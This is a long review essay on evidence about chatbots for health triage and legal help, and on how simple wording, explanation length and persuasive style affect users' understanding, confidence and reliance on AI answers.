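One study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, reported that it recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only four case descriptions, which covered an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers tested each description in 16 variations, so the figure represents 33 errors in 64 attempts. The paper attributes measured failures partly to the format of the test. No human users took part in either study.

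According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, ChatGPT Health was more likely to suggest less urgent care when the message played down the symptoms or mentioned friends or relatives who did. A patient who writes "it's probably nothing" could therefore get false reassurance about symptoms that the system would have flagged as dangerous if they had been described neutrally.

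OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect normal use because ChatGPT Health is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to a test based on single messages, but it is less convincing as an answer to the Oxford trial, in which people could send as many messages as they liked and still left out important details. John Mafi, a primary care physician quoted in the same report, called for controlled trials to show that the benefits outweigh the harms before companies release such systems.

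Another objection is that the participants' symptoms were invented. People who are really in pain can say where it hurts without consulting a text, and they have more reason to keep asking than someone paid £2.25 to take part in a study. But participants had a complete written description, while a real patient may be frightened and may not have noticed an important symptom. It is unclear which of these differences matters more. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests only once models succeed on invented ones.

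The control group also had good alternatives. The NHS website offers free medical information written for the public, and UK residents already know many of the services they had to choose between. A chatbot might compare better in a country without a trusted national website, or for someone who would otherwise look nothing up. The comparison would also be harder to repeat today. Search engines made only limited use of AI summaries in 2024, but a control group told to search as usual now might read AI-written answers too.

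A registered trial listed on Syfrah compares the Chinese language model DeepSeek with a search engine. Participants first judge a case without help, and the researchers then measure how much each tool improves their diagnosis and choice of care. The Oxford trial didn't measure participants' unaided judgment, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots or the control group's usual sources improved on it.

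### Assistants that ask before they answer

Chatbots could ask for the important details that many users left out. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, argues that chatbots need to ask better questions because patients may not know what is relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first complaint and the complete case that an exam question provides. It proposes testing whether models ask key questions before giving advice and whether they correct a patient's unsafe plans.

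*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google developed an assistant of this kind, called Wayfinding AI, through four small studies. In the first, ten people with questions about their own symptoms tried two versions. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked several questions before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked questions first, and some said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

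In the next study, the assistant gave longer replies, with its questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only one of ten participants answered the questions directly. Others hadn't noticed them or thought they were rhetorical. Participants said they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers but tended to scan them. A team that relied on these opinions might have kept the long format, even though it stopped people from giving the assistant the details it needed.

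The researchers then put the questions and the answer in separate columns. In a final study, 130 people tried both this version of Wayfinding AI and a standard Gemini model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Wayfinding AI asked specific questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the standard model. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the standard model. People found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but showed no clear preference for which one they would use next time.

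Sayres and colleagues did not check whether people reached the right conclusion or chose suitable care. The two assistants also differed in behavior and layout, so the study can't show how much the questions alone contributed.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google study, measured accuracy. It randomly assigned Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. The basic version let users lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed them, using either the standard questions that doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose.

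The researchers later asked participants what a healthcare provider had diagnosed, and checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. On average, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. The standard medical questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a good interview doesn't seem to need a fixed set of questions.

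These scores look far better than the 34.5% in the Oxford trial, but Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users believed after reading it. The closest Oxford figure is the share of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66–73%. Even that comparison is loose because the two studies scored answers differently. If Fitbit users were as poor at choosing from a list as the Oxford participants, many would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

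The accuracy figures also leave out most participants. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 reported a diagnosis from a provider, and physicians reviewed 517 of those cases. Anyone who stayed home because the chatbot wrongly reassured them would have had no diagnosis to report. The study can show that interviewing produced better lists of possible conditions among people who got a diagnosis, but not whether it led the right people to see a doctor.

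Other recent studies involve patients who have already decided to seek care. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two assistants designed to prepare them for an appointment. Clinicians judged the assistants' conversations more comprehensive and about equally safe. Users of the assistants more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They gave these ratings immediately after the conversation, before they could find out at an appointment whether they were better prepared.

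*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a Google chatbot that interviewed 98 patients of a Boston clinic in the days before their appointments, while doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation under the safety criteria they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

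A study of an AI symptom checker by Cotte and colleagues provides evidence on the decision to seek care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that people felt less uncertain after using the tool and made more appropriate use of healthcare. The study looked at the care people actually received as well as what they intended, which the Oxford trial could not do because its patients were imaginary. But everyone in the study used the tool, and some people might have changed their minds without it as their symptoms got better or worse.

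### Whether people follow a chatbot's advice

How much a chatbot's advice helps or harms people depends on whether they act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had a representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK population each talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

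Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. For this group, the researchers randomly varied whether GPT-4o's instructions emphasized safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether they included personal information about the user. A control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

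By then, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Giving GPT-4o personal information slightly raised the share who said they had followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two changes made no clear difference. GPT-4o's messages were also about the same length on average for people who followed its advice and people who didn't, though the researchers did not vary length at random.

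These figures are all self-reported. People may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers expected it, or may have counted something they were going to do anyway. The results therefore conflict less with the Oxford trial than they first appear to. Many Oxford participants failed to use a correct suggestion, but they had to pick out the right condition from several. Someone who talked to GPT-4o about sleeping badly could say they had followed its advice after trying just one of its tips.

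In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) found a lower rate in a survey of ordinary use. Of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, 30 (48%) said they had followed the advice and 12 (19%) had checked it elsewhere. Both shares were lower than those for information from search engines and health websites. The percentages are imprecise because the survey included so few chatbot users.

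Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. The rate of following advice stayed above 60% even when automated graders judged the stakes to be high, for example because the advice would be hard to reverse. They suggest that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

That conclusion depends on whether the advice deserved caution. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, which made up only 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote. They found no sign that harmful advice was more common when the stakes were high, so following high-stakes advice may have been reasonable in most cases. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice to find out whether people can tell good from bad. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a similar experiment on moral advice, in which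 people seldom adopted AI advice that came with bad reasons.

Following GPT-4o's advice brought no lasting benefits beyond those seen in the control group, which talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the control group. People who felt ready to make changes may have been more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

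Participants whose chatbot had their personal information reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but they did no better than the hobbies group. Everyone in the study talked to GPT-4o, so there was no comparison with people who had no conversation or talked to a friend. The participants who discussed their health came from a general population sample, not from patients seeking treatment. Well-being surveys would also be weak evidence of whether someone with a dangerous headache went to hospital in time.

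## Court opinions and legal advice explained by AI

Some people ask chatbots to explain an existing legal text, such as a Supreme Court opinion. Others want advice about their own problem, such as an eviction. Explaining an opinion is much like rewriting a scan report, because the facts and the conclusion are already on the page. To give advice, a chatbot has to get the facts from the user, as it does when someone asks whether to see a doctor about a headache.

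US law makes a similar distinction. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that people without a law license may generally give out legal information but may not apply the law to someone's situation. Courts call doing so the unauthorized practice of law. A model could explain court opinions well and still give bad advice, so each task needs its own evidence.

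### How GPT-4 simplified Supreme Court opinions

*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on AI explanations of court opinions. The researchers chose 15 well-known US Supreme Court decisions on abortion, affirmative action, labor, LGBT rights and police searches. Most of the opinions were too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they gave it the syllabus, a summary the court provides with each opinion.

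GPT-4 first cut the facts of each case to a sentence or two and summarized the majority's main arguments. It then rewrote the result in ten or fewer short paragraphs at a seventh-grade reading level, defining legal terms. A legal professional read all the summaries and judged them faithful to the opinions.

Shortening alone made the text harder to read. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher is easier, the syllabi scored about 40 and GPT-4's first summaries scored about 15. The final versions scored about 65.

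In July 2023, the researchers surveyed 120 people, half of whom had a college degree. Each person read summaries of five decisions, one on each topic. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned either GPT-4's simple summary or a short one that legal professionals had written for the website Justia. Participants then answered two factual questions, one about the area of law and one about which side the ruling favored.

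Almost everyone got the area of law right with either summary. Readers of GPT-4's summaries identified which side the ruling favored about 80% of the time, compared with about 69% for Justia's readers, a gain of 10.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 18). Because this question had only two possible answers, readers could often get it right by guessing. After the same rough correction for guessing as for jurors' answers, readers knew the answer an estimated 60% of the time with GPT-4's summary and 39% with Justia's.

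Google's simplified legal passages raised scores by only 3.5 points, but this is hard to compare with Ash's result. Ash's question was much easier, because readers only needed to know which way the judges had ruled, not why. The Justia summaries were also hard to read, although experts wrote them. They scored about 30 for reading ease, a level that suits university graduates. So GPT-4 might not have done better than a lawyer or journalist writing for a seventh-grader.

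People rated GPT-4's summaries as clearer, more often thought the level of detail was right, and were more willing to send them to a friend. People without a college degree preferred the AI version more strongly. Ash and colleagues present this as evidence that AI summaries help close a gap in comprehension, but they compared only the ratings by education, not the answers to the factual questions, so people without a degree may not have learned more from the summaries than other readers did.

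The two factual questions could not detect most errors in the summaries. In a summary about affirmative action in Michigan, GPT-4 wrote that the 14th Amendment "says that laws can't ignore race completely" and that this is called strict scrutiny. The amendment contains no such rule. Strict scrutiny is the demanding test that courts apply to laws that treat people differently by race, as GPT-4 correctly explained at the bottom of the same summary. In its summary of the decision on same-sex marriage, GPT-4 attributed to the couples four principles that the Court itself had set out. Readers could misunderstand either point and still know who won the case.

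A smaller study from China also suggests that people can report better understanding without clearly doing better on a test. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JudgmentLens*, an AI system that explains a court judgment and links each explanation to the passage it came from. Sixteen people without legal training read one judgment with the system and another as an ordinary PDF. They worked faster with the system and said they understood the decision better, but their graded answers did not reliably differ. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real gain.

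### Whether a clear summary informs or persuades

Ash and colleagues told GPT-4 to write "to persuade a reader to agree with the logic and conclusion" of the majority. They added this instruction because earlier summaries sometimes included counterarguments or commentary, and they wanted to present the court's opinion faithfully. But a writer can explain an argument faithfully without arguing for it. GPT-4's summary of a case about police tracking a suspect's car by GPS included the question of whether this was an unreasonable search, followed by the answer, "It's clear that it is." A neutral writer would have reported that the Court decided the tracking was an unreasonable search.

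GPT-4's summaries were also based only on the majority's side of each case, so a reader of the summary of the 2022 abortion decision would not learn why three justices dissented.

The instruction to persuade makes the gain in comprehension harder to interpret. Readers can identify a result more easily when a text is full of arguments for it, so some of the 10.7 points may have come from one-sidedness rather than plain wording. The survey had no question about whether readers agreed with the rulings, so its results can't show whether the summaries persuaded anyone.

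An older experiment suggests that wording alone can affect agreement with a court ruling. In *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, Hansford and Coe (2019) varied the complexity of the language describing two rulings. Complex language made people less likely to accept the less polarizing ruling. Hansford and Coe attribute this to lower processing fluency, or ease of reading. Readers of the simpler version may instead have understood the Court's reasons better and found them convincing.

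Simple news coverage may affect people differently from a simple account of a ruling. *Supreme Court Legitimacy in a New Media Era* (2026) predicted that simplistic coverage of an election law ruling would lower people's view of the Court's legitimacy, but found a significant effect of such coverage in only some versions of the analysis.

Ash's team has registered a much larger follow-up, *Complexity, Simplification, and Court Approval* (Ash, 2025), to test both understanding and approval. The first experiment would give 1,500 people four questions from the bar exam for lawyers, each with a plain summary, a legalistic one, no summary, or a choice of which to read. This would be a harder test of understanding than naming the winning side. The second experiment would show 6,000 to 10,000 people a plain summary of a majority opinion, a legalistic one, or an unrelated control text, then measure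 their attitudes to the ruling and the Court.

The researchers planned to finish by the end of July 2026 but do not appear to have published any results. If plain summaries raise approval, that alone won't show that readers were better informed. It would help to know whether approval rose mainly among people who could explain the Court's reasons, and whether it still rose when the summary included the dissent.

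The same team did include dissents in a YouTube field experiment, registered as *AI Legal Summaries and Online Discourse* (Ash, 2024). They planned to post AI summaries under randomly chosen videos about Supreme Court cases and study the comments that followed. The registry lists no results for this experiment either. Comments could show whether people repeated a legal argument, but not how well the many viewers who never comment understood it.

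### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) compared legal advice from ChatGPT-4o and from lawyers in three online experiments with 288 people in the UK. The 18 questions covered traffic, planning and property law and were modeled on real ones from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT answered each in a paragraph, and so did a lawyer who specialized in the subject.

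In the first two experiments, participants read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one.

| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, and the second experiment confirmed this. Among people who did know the source, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that naming the source changed the preference was weak. People felt fairly confident about acting on either kind of advice.

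In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. If one answer of each kind were picked at random, their ratings would identify the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

ChatGPT's answers scored as harder to read than the lawyers' answers, so simple wording can't explain why people preferred ChatGPT's advice. Its answers averaged 72 on the Lix index, which is based on sentence length and the share of long words, compared with 57 for the lawyers' answers. ChatGPT's answers were also shorter, averaging 124 words against 170, so brevity may have helped.

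Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while chatbots often sound overconfident. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

Being willing to act on advice is different from making a good decision, and the team did not check whether the advice was accurate. People were right to prefer ChatGPT's answers if those answers were better, but in some of the published examples, the lawyer raised a point that could change what the person should do.

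One tenant had a landlord's spoken permission to keep a dog, but the contract banned pets. ChatGPT answered that this permission could override the ban if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer called this a hard argument to make and warned that the contract might have a clause allowing changes only in writing, which courts would enforce. ChatGPT didn't mention this kind of clause, which the tenant would need to check for before relying on the landlord's promise.

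In another example, a council had rejected someone's plan for a metal fence, and ChatGPT advised the person to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its color or material, unless special rules apply, such as those in conservation areas. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

### Who is using chatbots for legal problems

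The British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those, about one in six, had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

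Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations with researchers. Many wanted advice about their rights, often over faulty goods, rent or dismissal from a job. Others wanted an explanation. One pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language." People also asked chatbots to draft complaints, check whether a lawyer had behaved properly, and reassure them. One conversation could therefore include both explanation and advice, and a user may not notice the shift between them.

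Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. The average user drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for people who didn't use a chatbot. But users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). The survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced the solicitor or whether these people couldn't have afforded one anyway. JUSTICE did not assess the quality of the replies or the outcomes of the disputes.

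More people in the United States are going to court without a lawyer. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for years, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490, up from an average of 23,210 between 2005 and 2022.

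Two findings suggest that AI contributed to the increase. It was concentrated in cases where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with almost none in complex fields such as patents. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. But everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase.

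Nearly all the growth came from people suing someone else. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly. Tenants facing eviction are usually defendants. The study did not cover state and local courts, which hear most civil cases.

More lawsuits would be good if chatbots let more people bring valid claims, but bad if they encouraged hopeless ones. Shah and Levy found that cases without lawyers ended in much the same ways as before and took about as long. But these cases made more work for courts. By the second quarter of 2025, they were generating 158% more filings, orders and other entries in their first six months than the earlier average.

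### What lawyers found in chatbots' advice

In November 2026, Escher's team published an audit of 23 models from 2023 to 2026. They collected 65 court rulings on people who had given legal help without a license, in fields such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. They turned each ruling into a conversation in which a user described the original client's problem and made three requests. They then used another language model to check whether each of the 26,910 replies contained legal advice, using rules they based on the rulings.

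By this measure, 58.4% of replies contained legal advice. Rates ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often. The researchers wrote the requests to draw out such advice, so chatbots may give it less often in ordinary use. The 58.4% includes both correct and incorrect advice.

Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and a change in company policy may explain part of the increase. In 2023, Anthropic instructed its models to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. Its 2026 guidance compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Fable 5 came out after this change, but the two models differ in other ways that could also have contributed.

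Most replies (81.0%) still suggested outside help, such as a lawyer or a legal aid organization, but only 61.5% recommended it strongly. Newer models appeared to do this less often, though that trend could be due to chance. The drop within conversations was clearer. For the typical model, the share of replies that suggested outside help fell by 12.6 percentage points between the first reply and the second, which a test of first replies alone would have missed.

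To judge quality, Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each. The lawyers found some false information but also criticized chatbots for failing to ask about important facts. A personal injury lawyer said that people tend to mention broken bones after a car crash, so a lawyer must also ask about signs of brain or nerve damage, which the chatbots in that lawyer's sample did not do.

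Chatbots also answered the question as the user framed it. When people asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, several models suggested bankruptcy or other ways to halt it. A foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about the person's finances and whether a delay would help them. Some people might do better to use the time to sell the house themselves for a higher price. Even recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made this mistake.

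Asking more questions can create a different danger, because users may disclose sensitive information to a chatbot without the legal confidentiality that normally protects conversations with a lawyer. One model's questions covered an immigrant's arrest history and whether they had overstayed a visa.

Forty conversations are too few to show how common these failures are. The lawyers also saw the researchers' own labels beside each conversation, which may have influenced them. They compared chatbots with competent lawyers, but many people can't afford a lawyer, and their realistic alternative may be a web search, a helpline or no help. The audit did not test whether a chatbot is better or worse than these.

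### A tenant with five days to respond

An invented example shows how an easy answer can fail. A tenant's heating has been broken for two months, and the tenant has stopped paying rent. On Thursday, June 4, a court summons arrives. Local rules give the tenant five days, not counting weekends, to send the court a written answer. If the tenant misses the deadline, the landlord wins by default, without a hearing.

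On Wednesday, June 10, the tenant asks a chatbot, "Can my landlord evict me for holding back rent when the heating is broken?" It replies, "You may have a good defense. In many places, you can hold back rent if your landlord won't fix the heating. Save your photos and repair requests, and show them to the judge at your hearing."

Each sentence could be accurate, and the tenant understands all of them. The tenant spends the next two evenings collecting photos, but the deadline passes on Thursday, June 11, and there is no hearing where the tenant can show them.

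| What the chatbot didn't ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did the papers come from a court or only from the landlord? | Only a court summons starts the five days |
| What day did they arrive? | The deadline is tomorrow |
| Have you sent the court an answer? | Without one, the defense will never be heard |

The tenant would probably rate this reply highly, pass a comprehension test on it and feel confident acting on it, but none of these measures would reveal that the reply leaves out the deadline.

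A safer reply could be just as easy to read: "Are these papers from a court, and what day did you get them? You may have only a few days to send the court a written answer. If you miss the deadline, you could lose your home without a hearing. Call the court or a legal aid office today." This reply puts the urgent step ahead of the tenant's question, and it works even if the chatbot doesn't know the local rules.

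The tenant might also have done better to ask for an explanation instead of advice. The summons would normally say how long the tenant had to respond, perhaps in a phrase such as "a responsive pleading within five days of service, exclusive of weekends." If the tenant had pasted in the whole document and asked what it meant, the chatbot could have used that rule, though it would still have needed the delivery date to work out the deadline.

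Real courts have similar problems. IAALS and NCSC (2026), two US organizations that work to improve courts, list deadlines that require calendar calculations among the procedures that people without lawyers struggle with. They say that in some types of case, people lose by default because of such procedures, without understanding what happened.

### Whether anyone has measured legal outcomes

None of the experiments described here followed people with real disputes to see whether AI help led to a better result. Ash's team tested knowledge of famous rulings, and Schneiders's team asked about imaginary problems. The California study of simplified court forms measured only comprehension.

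Escher and colleagues report that there is little evidence on whether chatbots improve legal outcomes. They cite research in which people who drafted court documents with AI had worse outcomes. That doesn't show that AI harmed their cases, because people with weak claims may find it harder to get a lawyer and so be more likely to use AI.

A randomized trial could avoid this problem, and trials of human legal help show that this is feasible. Shah and Levy cite experimental evidence that legal assistance materially improves recipients' outcomes. A court could give all tenants its usual leaflet, offer a randomly chosen group a chatbot as well, and use its own records to compare the two groups' outcomes.

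The trial would need to record who kept their home, how much they owed and whether they had more time to move, as well as who answered the summons on time. Suppose 50 of every 100 tenants answer on time with the leaflet alone and 70 with the chatbot. Twenty more would avoid losing by default, but some of them may have no valid defense and still lose their homes.

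## How answer length, explanations and warnings change users' confidence

People who feel well informed by a clear answer, like the tenant facing eviction, may not look for more help. Psychologists found signs of this in readers of popular science years before ChatGPT.

### Popular science and the need for experts

Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues tested the idea in *When science becomes too easy* (2017). Fradera (2017) reports in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* that 73 people in Germany imagined a friend had asked them about four health claims, such as that eating chilies lowers blood pressure. They then read a real article about research on each claim. Two articles came from publications for experts and two from the popular press, and the researchers hid where each had appeared.

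Participants found both kinds of article credible, but after reading a popular one they agreed more with the claim, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' explanation that simplified accounts may give readers the impression of "having already obtained a fairly complete picture."

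Articles for the two audiences differ in content as well as wording. An earlier experiment by Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), *The seduction of easiness*, avoided this problem by changing only the vocabulary. People read arguments about medical claims, with either many technical terms or familiar words in their place. The familiar words again made people agree more with the claim, trust their own judgment of it more, and have less desire to consult an expert.

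Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe the effects in this line of research as medium to large. They also note that many of the experiments used invented claims so that participants would have no prior opinion. Participants' judgments of those claims therefore could not be right or wrong. Some of their extra confidence may have been reasonable, because people who can follow an argument can more easily spot a flaw in it. But understanding a short text doesn't give readers the background to judge whether it is true.

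The 2021 paper adds an experiment with 43 German students who firmly believed that human activity is the main cause of climate change. Each student read four short texts, which were either easy or difficult to read and either supported or contradicted that belief. Easy wording affected students' judgments only when the text agreed with them. If the same is true of chatbots, people may be least likely to check a clear answer that confirms what they already suspected. However, the experiment was small and covered only one topic, and all the students were on the same side of the debate.

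Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found a similar pattern when they showed 179 people four animated videos about scientific studies, narrated either in plain language or in the style of a scientific abstract. The plain versions were easier to understand, made the studies seem more credible, and made people feel more able to evaluate them. But they didn't make people less inclined to take steps to learn more. Some participants had first watched a video designed to counteract the bias, but it made no difference.

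Other research suggests that simpler text is not always more convincing. Salzmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a text more credible when it had scientific features such as references and details of methods. A similar preference could help explain the appeal of ChatGPT's harder-to-read legal advice in the UK experiments. Salzmann and colleagues also describe a study in which plain language summaries made people more confident about deciding without an expert but also more interested in reading the full research.

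### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Chatbot users need to judge both the AI and themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 US adults to estimate how likely an AI answer was to be right.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The researchers treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They then had the model explain its answer. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation but not the probability, as is usual with a chatbot. For short trivia questions, the researchers instead asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true."

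Steyvers and colleagues compared the model's confidence with users' confidence in two ways. The first uses calibration error. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and averaging these gaps, with larger groups given more weight.

Calibration gap = users' calibration error − model's calibration error

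The second uses a discrimination score, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Discrimination gap = model's discrimination score − users' discrimination score

In the invented example below, a model and a user each rate the same ten answers, five of which are right.

| | Model's confidence | User's confidence |
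|---|---|---|
| More confident | 80% on five answers, four of them right | 90% on six answers, three of them right |
| Less confident | 30% on five answers, one of them right | 60% on four answers, two of them right |
| Calibration error | 5 points | 28 points |
| Discrimination score | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The user is 40 points too confident on six answers and 10 points too confident on four, an average of 28 points. The calibration gap is therefore 23 points. Half of the answers in each group are right, so the user's confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If ties count as half, the discrimination gap is 0.30.

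The real discrimination gaps were smaller than this but still large.

| Model and type of question | Model's score | Users' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Users were also worse calibrated than the model in all three cases, and they generally thought the AI was right more often than it was. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, users' calibration error was about 29 percentage points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than people who didn't.

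The choice of questions probably contributed to the overestimates. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have been overconfident here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap. The models' probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to users.

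### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how much confidence the explanations expressed and how long they were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence in it.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people used length as a simple cue to accuracy.

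In the popular science experiments, familiar words raised confidence, but here a shorter answer lowered it. A chatbot that uses simpler words and writes less could therefore raise or lower users' confidence. None of these experiments varied difficulty and length together.

People's confidence depended strongly on how sure the explanation sounded. They were least confident when the model wrote that it was not sure, more confident when it was "somewhat sure," and most confident when it was "sure." The model used each phrase whether or not its probabilities justified it. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to those probabilities, the researchers kept only the ratings in which an unsure model had sounded unsure and a confident model had sounded confident. Both gaps narrowed in this subset.

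The result comes from a simulation based on existing ratings, since no one used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People might pay more attention to "I'm not sure" once they learned that it was a reliable signal, or ignore it after seeing it many times.

Matched wording also didn't help people answer the questions. On the multiple-choice tests, participants gave their own answer after seeing the AI's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which answer is correct, although outside an experiment it might prompt them to ask an expert.

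The models in this study are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so trusting them does users less harm on average. Greater accuracy alone would not show whether users can better judge from the newer models' wording which answers to doubt.

### Explanations that increase reliance

More recent experiments have tested how explanations affect people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each. Some predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and others predicted whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time.

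One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were about equally long and hard to read, so length and reading level can't explain differences between the three styles.

Accuracy was about the same in every group, and so was the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. But people followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect on reliance, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

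People who saw explanations relied more on the AI, which was usually right, but their accuracy did not improve. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in an exploratory analysis, one they had not planned in advance. They found that people with explanations followed more of the AI's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. Following one extra right prediction and one extra wrong one leaves a person's score unchanged.

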